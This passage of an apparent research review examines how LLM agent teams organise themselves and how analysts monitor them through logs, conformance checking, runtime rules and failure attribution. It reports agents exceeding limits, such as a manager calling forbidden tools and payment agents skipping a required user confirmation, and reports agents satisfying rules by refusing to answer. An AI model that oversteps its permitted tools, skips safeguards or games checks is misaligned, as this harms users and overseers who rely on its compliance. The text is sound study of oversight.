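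The pilot suggests that seeing finished work mattered a great deal. Agents chose their own roles under three of the protocols, which produced the best result and the two worst. Agents that chose without seeing finished work did worse than agents whose coordinator assigned their roles. Dochkina also attributes the sequential protocol's success to the finished work that agents could read. The missing comparison is with a team that works in a fixed order with assigned roles. If that team also scored 0.875, we would have no reason to think that free choice had helped.

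Dochkina's separate comparison of free and fixed roles comes closer to testing the effect of choice. With eight agents, letting them choose their own roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594, or 3.5%, and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519, or 9.6%. Dochkina concludes that only sufficiently capable models benefit from organising themselves. This may be right, but two models are too few to locate a threshold, and the paper reports no significance test for either difference. GLM-5 also chose its own roles under the sequential protocol and did better there than with a coordinator, so its difficulty may have been choosing roles without enough information.

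A language model produced all the quality scores by rating accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use from 1 to 4, and Dochkina divided the total by 16. The 14% improvement is therefore a rise from about 12.3 points to 14. Nobody checked the ratings against human judgement, and Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer answers. Both protocols had the same judge, so the improvement can't come from one judge being stricter than another, but the judge could still favour the kind of text that one protocol produces. The tasks were also synthetic, so the improvement may not carry over to real work.

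### Changing one authority link

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tried to change only one authority link. Their teams resemble the market-report team. A researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager produce business reports from product listings and customer reviews. For each of 43 laptops, a hierarchical team and a flat team each wrote a report, with the same model in each role.

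The researchers describe the difference between the hierarchical and flat teams using terms from the MOISE+ model. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject a worker's output and oblige the worker to revise it, up to twice per run. In the flat team, the manager passed the work on and had permission only to comment. Five language models then scored every report from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
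|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.715 | 4.621 |
| Strategic depth (part of utility) | 4.698 | 4.560 |
| Conciseness (part of writing clarity) | 4.179 | 3.981 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used per report | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat teams scored higher on utility by an average of 0.094 points on the five-point scale, a small but fairly consistent difference (*d* = 0.42, *p* = 0.009). Here *d* is the average difference within a pair of reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The flat teams also scored higher on writing clarity (*d* = 0.34, *p* = 0.030), but this result was no longer significant when the researchers left out any one of three judges.

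The drafts suggest that the two kinds of team diverged after the manager intervened. The hierarchical team's first draft, written before then, did not differ significantly from the flat team's report in length, variety of vocabulary or hedging. In the 31 runs with a second draft, the writer added 1.95 hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words. The median revision kept 88% of the previous draft in the same order. The writer complied with the order to revise, but mostly by softening its claims. These findings come from counting words, so they do not depend on the judges, but they also do not establish that the first drafts were equally good.

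In 11 of the 43 hierarchical runs, the manager never sent work back, and those reports scored slightly higher than the flat teams' reports, although not significantly. Writing clarity was about 0.14 points lower for each time the manager sent work back. But the manager chose when to intervene, so weak work may have caused both the orders and the low scores. The comparison of drafts is stronger evidence that an authority link changes a report when the manager uses it, because the writer and product are the same before and after an order.

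The experiment still does not isolate authority completely because, according to its supplement, the managers' prompts differed in three connected ways. The hierarchical manager could reject work, could send the team back to an earlier step, and reviewed everything the team had written. The flat manager saw only the latest output.

Flat teams also never revised their reports, so the experiment compares revising under orders with not revising at all. A colleague's suggestion might have made the writer hedge just as much. To separate the effect of authority from the effect of revision, the researchers would need a third version in which a colleague suggests revisions that the writer is free to refuse.

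The evidence about quality is also uncertain. The five model judges agreed poorly on absolute scores, although all of them favoured the flat teams on utility. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote which. They chose the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 cases where they had a preference, which is close to chance. One rater preferred it in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19. People may miss a difference that the models detect, or the models may all penalise hedging more than readers of business reports would.

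### When a hierarchy performs better

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *OrgAgent*. They organised agents into three layers, like a company. Executives plan the work and choose the workers, a drafter writes an answer that a reviewer or specialist may check, and a final layer controls the output. In the flat version, most of the same agents discuss the question as peers. The table gives the flat team's scores first, then the hierarchical team's.

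| Benchmark | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue: combining facts from several passages | 50.3; 69.0 | 48.4; 57.6 | 14.6; 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0: reading comprehension | 28.8; 63.4 | 31.1; 63.1 | 28.2; 44.8 |
| MuSR: reasoning about long stories | 62.5; 64.8 | 69.0; 59.5 | 37.4; 34.0 |

The hierarchy did better than the flat team with all three models on the first two benchmarks, and its score on SQuAD 2.0 was about double the flat team's with two of the models. On MuSR, it did slightly better with one model and worse with the other two. It also used between 46% and 79% fewer tokens.

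Some questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the text, and the right response is to decline. The flat teams declined at most 3% of these questions, while the hierarchical teams declined between 14% and 40%, depending on the model and settings. This difference explains part of the improvement. With GPT-OSS-120B, the flat team never declined, while the hierarchical team declined 37% of the unanswerable questions. If half the questions were unanswerable, this would account for about 18 points of the 32-point increase in score.

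The form of the answers could explain some of the rest. The score rewards overlap with a reference answer and penalises extra words, so a ten-word sentence that contains both words of a two-word reference scores only 33 out of 100. The hierarchy has a separate final layer that puts answers into the required form, so its advantage might come partly from shorter answers. Wang and colleagues do not test this.

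Agachan and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible because a manager with the power to reject work helps when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only offer an opinion. Their data cannot confirm that such a manager helps when it can verify work, since almost every report from both kinds of team had all the product specifications right, which left a manager almost nothing to correct. OrgAgent's results on MuSR count against a simple version of the explanation, because that benchmark has definite answers and the hierarchy still did worse with two of the three models.

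The two studies also use "hierarchy" for different arrangements. In OrgAgent, the hierarchy limits who talks to whom and leaves most of the workers unused on some questions, whereas all seven agents in the flat team discuss every question. In the study by Agachan and colleagues, the hierarchy adds rounds of revision to a process that otherwise runs straight through. This probably explains why OrgAgent's hierarchy used far fewer tokens than its flat alternative and the other hierarchy used 51.5% more. OrgAgent's two teams also differ in how they communicate, how many agents are active and how they produce the final answer, so we cannot attribute the hierarchy's improvement to authority.

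*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a single agent and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. Teams with a central coordinator outperformed the single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis. Teams whose members messaged each other directly, without a coordinator, did best on web browsing, where they outperformed the single agent by 9.2%. In a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

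These results favour choosing a structure to suit the task. They also offer one argument for a central coordinator, that it can catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents and 4.4 in teams with central coordination. They attribute the difference to checks that intercept errors before the team combines its work. Dochkina's coordinator assigns roles at the start but does not review the other agents' work, so an experiment in which it does worse is weak evidence against one that checks the work.

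### A leader the workers cannot see

Workers can be under an authority they don't know about. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) compared teams with a visible leader, teams with a hidden orchestrator and teams of equals in 365 runs, each with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. The visible leader shared summaries of the discussion under its own name. The hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages, which the workers saw as automatic updates to team policy. Half of the conditions included long ethical instructions in every agent's prompt.

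In the first task, the agents lived in a fictional facility that made increasingly coercive demands. They could speak publicly, write to particular agents or write privately in a channel that only the researcher could read. Fukui combined three standardised counts into a "dissociation index":

share of actions that are private + protective words − sexual words.

With the ethical instructions, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.975 standard deviations higher on the index than teams with a visible leader (95% interval 0.481 to 1.548). Teams with a visible leader did not differ significantly from teams of equals.

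The index measures word counts and the use of a private channel, although its name suggests a psychological condition. Fukui also notes that nobody has systematically checked whether the keywords capture the intended concepts. Teams with hidden orchestrators used the fewest protective words, which on its own would lower the index. Removing the sexual words from the formula made the difference larger. Most of the effect must therefore come from private writing, which is easier to interpret directly. The next table gives the figures for teams with the ethical instructions.

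| Agent | Share of actions that were private | Words spoken publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Workers with a visible leader | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Workers with a hidden orchestrator | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Equal team members | 6.1% | 1,336 |

The hidden orchestrator wrote privately about four times as often as its workers (*d* = 3.56). This is the largest effect in Fukui's study, although it comes from an exploratory analysis that was not preregistered. The orchestrator may simply have been following its role. According to its prompt, the members did not know it existed and could not directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak publicly.

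The prompts also gave the two kinds of leader different jobs. They told the visible leader to give instructions, evaluate work and make final decisions, but described the hidden orchestrator as a coordinator who organises the discussion. Any difference in the leaders' effects could therefore come from the authority they had as well as from its visibility. Their workers also received different messages, and a policy update may carry more weight than a colleague's summary.

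In a second task, the teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. A keyword search indicated that all 125 teams found at least one of them, so the task could not show whether a hidden orchestrator made the work worse. The same search also matched all 60 reviews of a document without planted errors, so some of its keywords were evidently too general to show that a team had found a particular error.

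The experiment's set-up illustrates a problem with inferring an organisation from what its members see or say. Fukui searched the workers' public and private messages for signs that they had noticed the orchestrator, and all 16 matches were false alarms. An analyst who read only what the workers could see, or asked them who was in charge, would probably conclude that the team consisted of equals following a policy. The orchestrator's authority would appear only in its prompt and in the record of its edits to the messages.

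### Performance and ease of explanation

A team can perform better without being easier to explain. Across Dochkina's experiments, groups of eight agents used 5,006 different role names, and groups of 64 used 5,010. In ten tasks under the sequential protocol, 16 agents used 115 names. Dochkina treats this variety as a strength because a language model can change its speciality freely. But if a role has appeared only once, an analyst cannot compare an agent's behaviour with what that role usually involves. The counts also include only names, so "security reviewer" and "security auditor" would be counted separately even if they described the same work.

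Dochkina also reports that the agents formed shallow hierarchies without being told to. Depth, measured as the longest chain of agents that depend on one another, averaged 1.22 on the simplest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest, and rose from 1 to 2 as groups grew from 4 agents to 64. Dochkina interprets this as no more than two layers of management. But, as with the dependencies in KARMA, an agent can depend on another without taking orders from it.

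The sequential protocol makes one part of an explanation easier because its fixed order means an agent's work in a task can influence only later agents. If the fifth agent introduces a false figure, an analyst can rule out that figure as the source of anything the first four wrote. This benefit comes from the designer's ordering rule and would remain if the designer also assigned the roles.

Fixed titles also leave a lot unexplained. In OrgAgent, the executives choose which of six specialists will act as drafter. Under the same organisation chart, teams using GPT-5 mini chose the specialist in interpreting a subject area for 87.5% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, whereas teams using GPT-OSS-120B chose the reasoning specialist for 73.5%. An analyst can tell from the title "drafter" that an agent will write the answer, but has to know the underlying model to predict which specialist it will be.

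A team that performs better can also be easier to explain, as with the flat teams that Agachan and colleagues studied. The writer in those teams produced only one draft, so an analyst who found a vague claim in the report would know when it had appeared. In the hierarchical teams, the claim might have been in the first draft, or the writer might have added it after an order from the manager. An analyst can find out when the wording changed from the saved drafts, but couldn't from a log that kept only the final report.

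Majority voting can make a system more resistant to sabotage but also make responsibility harder to assign, because when all members vote for the same wrong answer, each has a degree of responsibility below 1.

None of these experiments measured how well a person could explain what a team had done. A direct test would be to plant the same error in flat and hierarchical teams, give analysts the logs, and compare how often they found its source in each type of team.

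## Comparing execution records with the specified workflow and chain of command

An analyst who has a team's logs and its specification can compare the two without running a second team. The methods come from process mining, which researchers developed to study how work moves through companies. Process discovery uses records of what happened to build a model, such as a diagram of which step follows which. Conformance checking compares records with a model and finds where they differ. It can find the individual step at which a run departed from the specification, whereas TEMM's consistency score compares whole organisations.

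The result depends on which model the runs are compared with. If the writer agent always leads, the runs will match a model discovered from earlier runs but depart from the designer's chart.

### What the log must contain

Process mining starts from an event log, in which each run is a case and each case is a sequence of events. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), for example, a case is one conversation and the events are its messages. To check a chain of command, the log must give each event's sender, receiver, action and time, and the analyst must know whether the receiver followed each instruction. This invented extract comes from another run of the market-report team:

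| Time | Sender | Receiver | Action | Followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Manager | Researcher | instruct: collect sales figures | yes |
| 10:05 | Writer | Researcher | instruct: use last year's web page | yes |
| 10:09 | Researcher | Writer | hand over the figures | – |
| 10:20 | Manager | Checker | instruct: check every claim | no |
| 10:21 | Writer | Checker | instruct: check only the summary | yes |

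The last column is the most informative but also the hardest to fill in, because the analyst has to judge it from what the receiver did afterwards. For example, the checker received conflicting orders at 10:20 and 10:21, and it followed the writer's.

The analyst also needs a record of the permissions in force at each moment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that permissions can change during a long task. If the manager had put the writer in charge of sources at 10:04, the order at 10:05 would conform to the specification.

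Many logs lack the information needed for this comparison. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares 16 approaches to logging. Most of these approaches record an agent's own model and tool calls in detail, but they record messages between agents less consistently, and fewer record permissions or reasoning. Wang, Sun and colleagues also warn that converting logs to a common format does not give their entries a common meaning. A "hand-off" might transfer control of the task in one system and only send a copy of the work in another.

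### Comparing hand-offs

The simplest comparison uses only the order in which agents worked. In a constructed example, agent A should pass a report to B, B to C, and C to D under the specification, but in one run B passes it straight to D.

- The specified transitions are A–B, B–C and C–D.
- The observed transitions are A–B and B–D.

One of the three specified transitions occurred, so recall is 1/3. One of the two observed transitions was specified, so precision is 1/2. Low recall indicates missing transitions, and low precision indicates extra ones. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, called F1, is 2 × (1/3) × (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2), or 0.4. Three of the four agents took part, but the score is low because leaving out C removed two specified transitions and created a new one.

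In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) call this F1 score the Agentic Success Rate (ASR). They applied it to a payment system whose agents register cards, retrieve saved cards, process payments and reject irrelevant requests. They ran the system with each of 18 language models, five times on each of 1,000 requests, for 90,000 runs in total.

The specified payment path has 10 transitions and includes a return to an agent that asks the user to confirm. With 10 of the models, the system sometimes skipped this confirmation when the user made a direct request such as "Process my payment". The shortcut had eight transitions, all of them on the specified path, so its precision was 100%, its recall 80% and its ASR 88.9%.

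Four of these models, including GPT-4.1, completed every payment task successfully. They also had perfect scores on an older measure that ignores the order of hand-offs. That measure probably missed the shortcut because every kind of hand-off on the specified path still occurred at least once.

The averages also indicate how often each model took the shortcut, because each model had 1,250 payment runs and the shortcut lowers a run's score by 11.1 points. Huang and colleagues do not report the counts in the last column, which are calculated from their figures.

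| Model | Task success | ASR | Estimated runs without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 99.99% | 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 100% | 99.97% | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 99.97% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 99.96% | 4 or 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.28% | 47.83% | at least 610 |

Huang and colleagues describe all 10 models as systematically skipping the confirmation. The deviation always took the same form, but its frequency varied. It was very rare in the four models with perfect task success, while about nine in ten of Qwen2.5 7B's successful payments must have skipped the confirmation. An average ASR obscures this difference, so when one step is essential, counting the runs that lack it is more informative.

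ASR can also fail to detect steps taken in the wrong order, because it compares only adjacent pairs. Suppose a manager must consult the researcher and then the checker, and each reports back. The specified path is manager, researcher, manager, checker, manager. If the manager consults the checker first, the run still contains the same four transitions, and its ASR is 100%. This error is especially likely in teams with a strict hierarchy, because their work keeps returning to the manager.

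### The instruction graph

Hand-offs show where the work went, but not who was in charge of it. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) separates a system's control graph, which contains the permitted delegations and hand-offs, from its message graph, which specifies who receives each output. Neither graph shows who obeyed whom. An analyst can show this with an instruction graph, which has an arrow from one agent to another for each instruction that the receiver accepted.

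In this constructed example, the log of the market-report team contains 20 accepted instructions:

| Sender | To researcher | To writer | To checker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Writer | 7 | – | 5 | 12 |
| Checker | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Only the manager has authority links, so 6 of the 20 instructions (30%) conform to the specification. The writer gave 60% of the accepted instructions, so by these counts the writer leads in practice.

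Four agents have 12 possible links for sending instructions, and the specification gives authority on three of them. If each instruction had used a link at random, about 25% would have conformed, which is close to the 30% that did. The specified chain of command therefore predicts very little about who instructs whom in this team.

Counting authority links instead of instructions would be misleading. The manager used all three of its links at least once, so recall over links is 100%, even though it gave fewer than a third of the instructions.

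The graph also depends on how the analyst labels free text. "Could you look at last year's figures?" may be an instruction, a suggestion or a question. The study of conversational workflows had a language model read all the sessions, write a list of activity labels and apply them to each turn. This groups different wordings of the same activity, but can also merge an order with a suggestion. An analyst can test how much the labels matter by changing some and recalculating the result. If four of the writer's 12 instructions were only suggestions, conformance would rise to 6/16, or 37.5%, and the writer would still have given more instructions than the manager, eight to six. The manager would have given more only if at least seven of the 12 were mislabelled.

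Even accurate counts of accepted instructions do not measure influence, because the writer may be passing on orders or repeating what the researcher had already decided. The researcher may also obey everyone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that language models tend to trust the requests they receive, so an agent may treat a colleague's request as an authorised instruction. In that case, the writer leads only because it sends the most instructions, and any agent that sent as many would lead just as well. Comparing the share of each sender's instructions that the researcher accepts would help to show whether the researcher favours the writer or the writer just sends more instructions.

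A team can also follow its chain of command and divide the work in a way nobody planned. Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, simulated a year in a software company with 15 agents in three tiers. The system assigned tasks only along permitted links, so an assignment could not break the chain of command. The researchers then compared each worker role's share of the tasks with the share that experts expected. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for actual shares *p* and expected shares *q* is usually

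Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>).

The divergence is 0 when the actual shares of work match the expected ones. If two workers are each expected to do half the work but one does three quarters, the divergence is about 0.19 bits. With weaker language models, some roles did far too much of the work and others almost none. Because the experts' shares were expectations rather than duties, a high divergence is a reason to investigate and should not be counted as a breach.

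### Discovering what agents usually do

Process discovery can find behaviour that the designer did not think to write a rule for. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) applied it to three agents that do arithmetic. A decomposer breaks an expression into steps, a calculator works them out with tools for operations such as addition and subtraction, and a manager delegates. The manager's prompt prohibited it from calling the tools itself.

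The researchers gave the team the expression 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5 in 290 runs. They merged the logs into graphs that treated each combination of agent and tool as a separate activity, such as "manager adds" or "calculator adds". In most runs, the manager used the tools itself. In some, the language model added parentheses to the expression, and the calculator called a tool to evaluate them.

Fournier and colleagues first tried to correct the manager by giving it an empty list of tools, but it still called some. All the tool calls came from the calculator only after the researchers also made the wording of the task and the manager's prompt stricter. The empty tool list did not work as an enforced limit, though it looks like one, and nobody could have learned this from the specification.

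When agents take different paths, Fournier and colleagues call the branch a decision point if the designer intended the choice and a variation point if the specification left it open. For example, after the calculator divided, sometimes it did the addition and sometimes the manager did. The researchers used a language model to look for this branch in the specification. It found the instruction about the order of operations, which explains why addition follows division but not why the agent doing the addition varied. The designer still had to decide whether the variation was acceptable.

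The study also shows how many runs such findings require. To estimate the share *p* of runs that take a branch, within a margin of error *E*, the usual approximation is

*n* = *Z*<sup>2</sup>*p*(1 − *p*)/*E*<sup>2</sup>,

where *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Only 122 runs reached the branch after division, which gave a margin of about 5.7 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take 157. Rare behaviour requires more. For a 95% chance of seeing a path that agents take 1% of the time, about 299 runs must reach the branch. All the runs here used one expression, so even a large sample would not show how the manager behaves on other tasks.

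Logs of realistic tasks contain far more varied sequences. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce them to finite-state machines, also called automata, which are diagrams of states joined by labelled transitions. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each run into a sequence of activities, such as "search" and "edit".
2. Combine the sequences into a tree that branches wherever they differ.
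3. Merge all points in the tree that the same activity leads to.
4. Remove any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way to continue.

The machine has one state for each activity and one for the start. On twelve public datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states. Their replay fitness, the share of steps they could replay, averaged at least 99.7% on held-out runs.

Merging makes the machines compact but discards everything except the latest activity. If runs follow the order user, search, edit, search, execute, merging the two searches creates a machine that also accepts user, search, execute, in which the agent never edits anything. Missing steps were therefore the hardest change to detect. When the researchers deleted a step from a run, the machines rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset. A machine built this way from the specified payment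 path would accept the shortcut that skips confirmation, because all eight of the shortcut's transitions occur on that path.

High replay fitness also doesn't mean that a run succeeded. In Cho and colleagues' tests, replay fitness predicted task failure no better than chance, because a failed run can consist entirely of ordinary steps. More detailed features, such as how often the agent visited each state and how unusual its transitions were, predicted failure much better. On the dataset where they worked best, they ranked a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94% of the time.

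Cho and colleagues argue that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure of behaviour more than the language model does. They merged runs from four models on a set of customer-service tasks into one state machine, which could replay each model's runs perfectly. This is weak evidence, because merging guarantees that a machine can replay almost everything that went into it. The overlap between separate machines built for the four models is more informative: they shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. If this holds for teams, a regular division of work may come largely from the surrounding software, even when the specification doesn't describe that division.

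### Checking rules while agents act

A designer may prefer to catch a breach before the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation". Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

1 − (total weight of broken rules)/(total weight of all rules).

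The same rules can be used to score a finished run or to check each tool call before it happens. Some rules can only be judged at the end. If a rule requires a citation after each search, a missing citation isn't a breach until the run ends, because the agent may still add one. But a rule that requires a search before the answer can be enforced during the run, by blocking any answer given before a search.

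Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial arithmetic procedures and found that correct answers and correct procedure often did not occur together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly with a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score of 0.874 but answered only 43.3% correctly.

Stricter enforcement did not always improve compliance. Blocking a forbidden call with a warning, but allowing the agent to repeat it, raised the score for five of the seven models. Ending the run after three breaches of the same rule gave three models their lowest scores, below their scores without enforcement. (The paper's text gives four, but its table shows three.) An agent whose run has ended cannot recover from its mistake. Elkoussy and Perez's scheme covers a single agent's tool calls and excludes coordination between agents.

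Runtime verification checks a running system against formal rules. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) applies it to messages between agents in JaCaMo, a platform whose organisational part uses the Moise model. One component observes every message, and another converts it into a standard format and sends it to a monitor, which checks it against the rules. If a message breaks a rule, a special agent can warn the agents involved.

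Their example is a system that helps a hospital operator allocate beds. One rule requires the operator to decide what to do with a validated plan before changing the subject. Another requires an agent that receives a question to answer it before the conversation moves on:

question(*a*, *b*), then answer(*b*, *a*).

The variables *a* and *b* take their values from the question. If the validator asks the database agent something, only the database agent's answer to the validator satisfies the rule. The designer can therefore write one rule for all agents, including any that join later. A similar rule could require the checker to carry out or openly refuse the manager's order before accepting a conflicting one from the writer.

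However, the rule as written allows only one exchange at a time. If two other agents start an exchange while the database agent is preparing its answer, the monitor will report a violation even though no agent has ignored a question. A designer could correct this, since the rule language can express interleaved conversations.

Engelmann and colleagues demonstrate the system on these two rules but don't report how often it misses violations or raises false alarms. Their task is also easier than monitoring a language-model team, because each message has a field that identifies it as a question or an assertion. To monitor free text, the system would need a language model to classify the messages, and misclassified messages would cause errors in the monitoring.

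### Sensible deviations and loose specifications

A breach of the workflow may be good judgement. For example, asking for confirmation might seem pointless when a user has typed "Process my payment", which arguably confirms the payment already. But the confirmation step also protects the user from an incorrect amount, and Huang and colleagues note that the payment-card industry requires workflows that an auditor can check. The shortcut scores 88.9% whether or not it was justified, so an analyst has to know what the missing step was for to interpret the score.

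Fixed rules work especially poorly for workflow changes that depend on what an agent finds. If a search returns nothing, it makes sense to skip the step that analyses the results, but doing so breaches a rule that requires that step. The designer can write an exception if somebody foresees the case.

Another option is to compare the milestones that runs reach, such as "the team has this year's sales figures", whichever agent found them. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this, developed after interviews with five developers, who said that different runs often get the same information by different routes. Comparing milestones avoids penalising harmless detours, but it removes the evidence about the chain of command, because two runs can reach every milestone even if the manager was in charge of one and the writer was in charge of the other.

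The opposite problem is a specification that almost any behaviour satisfies. In process mining, a model that allows nearly every activity to follow every other is called a flower model, because the loops around the centre of its diagram look like petals. Cho and colleagues report that standard discovery methods tend to produce such models from agents' logs. Conformance to these models is high, but it means almost nothing because nearly any log would conform. Similarly, if the market-report team's chart let every member give orders to every other, all 20 instructions would conform, and the result would be just as uninformative.

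An agent can also satisfy a rule by doing nothing. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's tests, every file or function an agent named in its answer had to appear in the output of its tools. An agent that refused to answer named nothing, so it complied. When the researchers told the models to answer only from evidence the models had retrieved, the larger ones complied more often, but mostly by refusing to answer.

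Shuffling execution records can test whether a specification is too loose. Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps of real runs, and on eight datasets their machines rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs. An analyst could do the same with a specified workflow. If shuffled runs conform about as often as real ones, the specification does not constrain the order of the work, and high conformance does not show that the agents followed it.

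### Testing influence by rerunning the team

An analyst can test whether the writer's instructions make a difference by restoring the team to its state just before an instruction and rerunning it with that instruction changed. Yan and colleagues describe an existing tool, AGDebugger, that lets developers reset messages and shows the resulting runs as branches. The same technique can help find the cause of a failure, but testing influence is useful even when nothing has gone wrong.

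For the writer's order to use last year's web page, the analyst could compare several versions of the run:

- the researcher receives the original order;
- it receives a neutral message of similar length;
- it receives an order to use a different page;
- it receives the original words under the checker's name.

Each version needs many reruns. Suppose the researcher uses last year's page in 45 of 50 reruns with the original order and in 20 of 50 with the neutral message. The order then raises the rate by 50 percentage points, from 40% to 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 34 to 66 points. Someone reading only the log would have attributed all 45 cases to the writer, although the researcher would probably have chosen that page in about 20 of them anyway.

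The version sent under the checker's name tests whether the sender matters. If the researcher still uses the page in 44 of 50 reruns, it is responding to the words, and the writer has no special authority over it. If the number falls to 22, the researcher treats the writer differently from the checker. Sending the same words under the manager's name would show whether the specified leader has more influence than the writer or the checker.

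Removing the writer altogether tests instead whether the team depends on it. Without the writer, the checker might start giving the same orders, and the report might come out much the same. This would show that the team can replace its leader, but the writer could still have influenced the original run.

The reliability of a rerun depends on how fully the analyst can restore the original state. The web page that the researcher used may have changed since the original run, and a tool that sent an email or made a payment would do so again unless the analyst replaced it with a simulation. The result also applies only to one instruction at one moment. To establish that the writer regularly leads, the analyst would have to repeat the test on a sample of instructions from many runs, including some instructions that the manager gave.

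## Tracing a failure back to an agent

Rerunning a team with one instruction changed can show whether that instruction mattered, but after a failed run, a designer usually wants to know where the team went wrong. Failure attribution is the search for the agent and the step that caused the failure. It is the most direct measure of how well an analyst can identify what was responsible after a run, because researchers can score each answer as right or wrong. Conformance checking, by contrast, finds breaches whether or not they did any harm.

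The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let *τ*<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup> be the run that results from replacing agent *i*'s error at step *t* with a correct action. The error is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>) = 0. If a run contains several decisive errors, the definition selects the earliest.

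### An invented figure and a missed check

Suppose the market-report team has to report how a company's sales changed last quarter, and the run goes as follows.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | asks for the report |
| 2 | Researcher | finds no figure and invents one, a rise of 12% |
| 3 | Writer | puts the 12% in the draft |
| 4 | Checker | approves the draft without opening the source |
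| 5 | Manager | delivers the report |

To find the decisive errors, we correct one action at a time. If the researcher had admitted at step 2 that it had found nothing, the false figure would never have reached the draft. If the checker had opened the source at step 4, it would have caught the figure. Both errors are decisive, and each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. The researcher's error came first, so the definition selects the researcher at step 2.

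Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the step at which failure became inevitable, and consider a run recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching the error. In their example, an agent states a false fact, and two steps later a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it. They attribute the failure to the verifier. By this rule, they would attribute it to the agent that invented the fact if no later agent had the job of catching the error.

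| Rule | Checker must check every figure | Checker has no such duty |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | researcher, step 2 | researcher, step 2 |
| TraceElephant | checker, step 4 | researcher, step 2 |

The agents do the same things in both columns, so an analyst applying the TraceElephant rule needs the specification as well as the record. In Chen and colleagues' formula for the rule, failure is inevitable once every feasible continuation of the run fails, regardless of the agents' duties. Taken literally, this could clear the researcher even in a team without a checker, since another agent might notice the false figure by luck. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their explanation in words, where they consider whose job it was to correct the error.

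Emergent organisation makes the rule harder to apply, because the analyst must first decide whether duties come from the specified or the emergent organisation. Suppose the writer tells the checker before step 4 to read only the summary, as it does in most runs, and the checker complies. On the chart, the checker still has to check every claim, so the failure belongs to the checker. In the team's usual practice, nobody checks figures outside the summary, so the failure would move back to the researcher. The writer's order may also be a decisive error if the checker would otherwise have opened the source.

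### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for failure attribution, Who&When, from 184 logs of failed runs. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for the task and gave its agents names, prompts and tools. These logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with five specialised agents, and have up to 130 steps. The benchmark covers 127 systems if each CaptainAgent team is counted separately.

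Three experts labelled each log with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. This took them about 84 hours in total. The labels are their judgements of what a correction would have achieved. The guidelines required them to name one agent for every failure, even if none had made an obvious mistake. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts chose the one with the most serious mistake. That may not be the earliest decisive error, so the labels can differ from the benchmark's own definition.

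The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, attribute the failures by three methods:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be an error.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

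The table averages the results over both types of log, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
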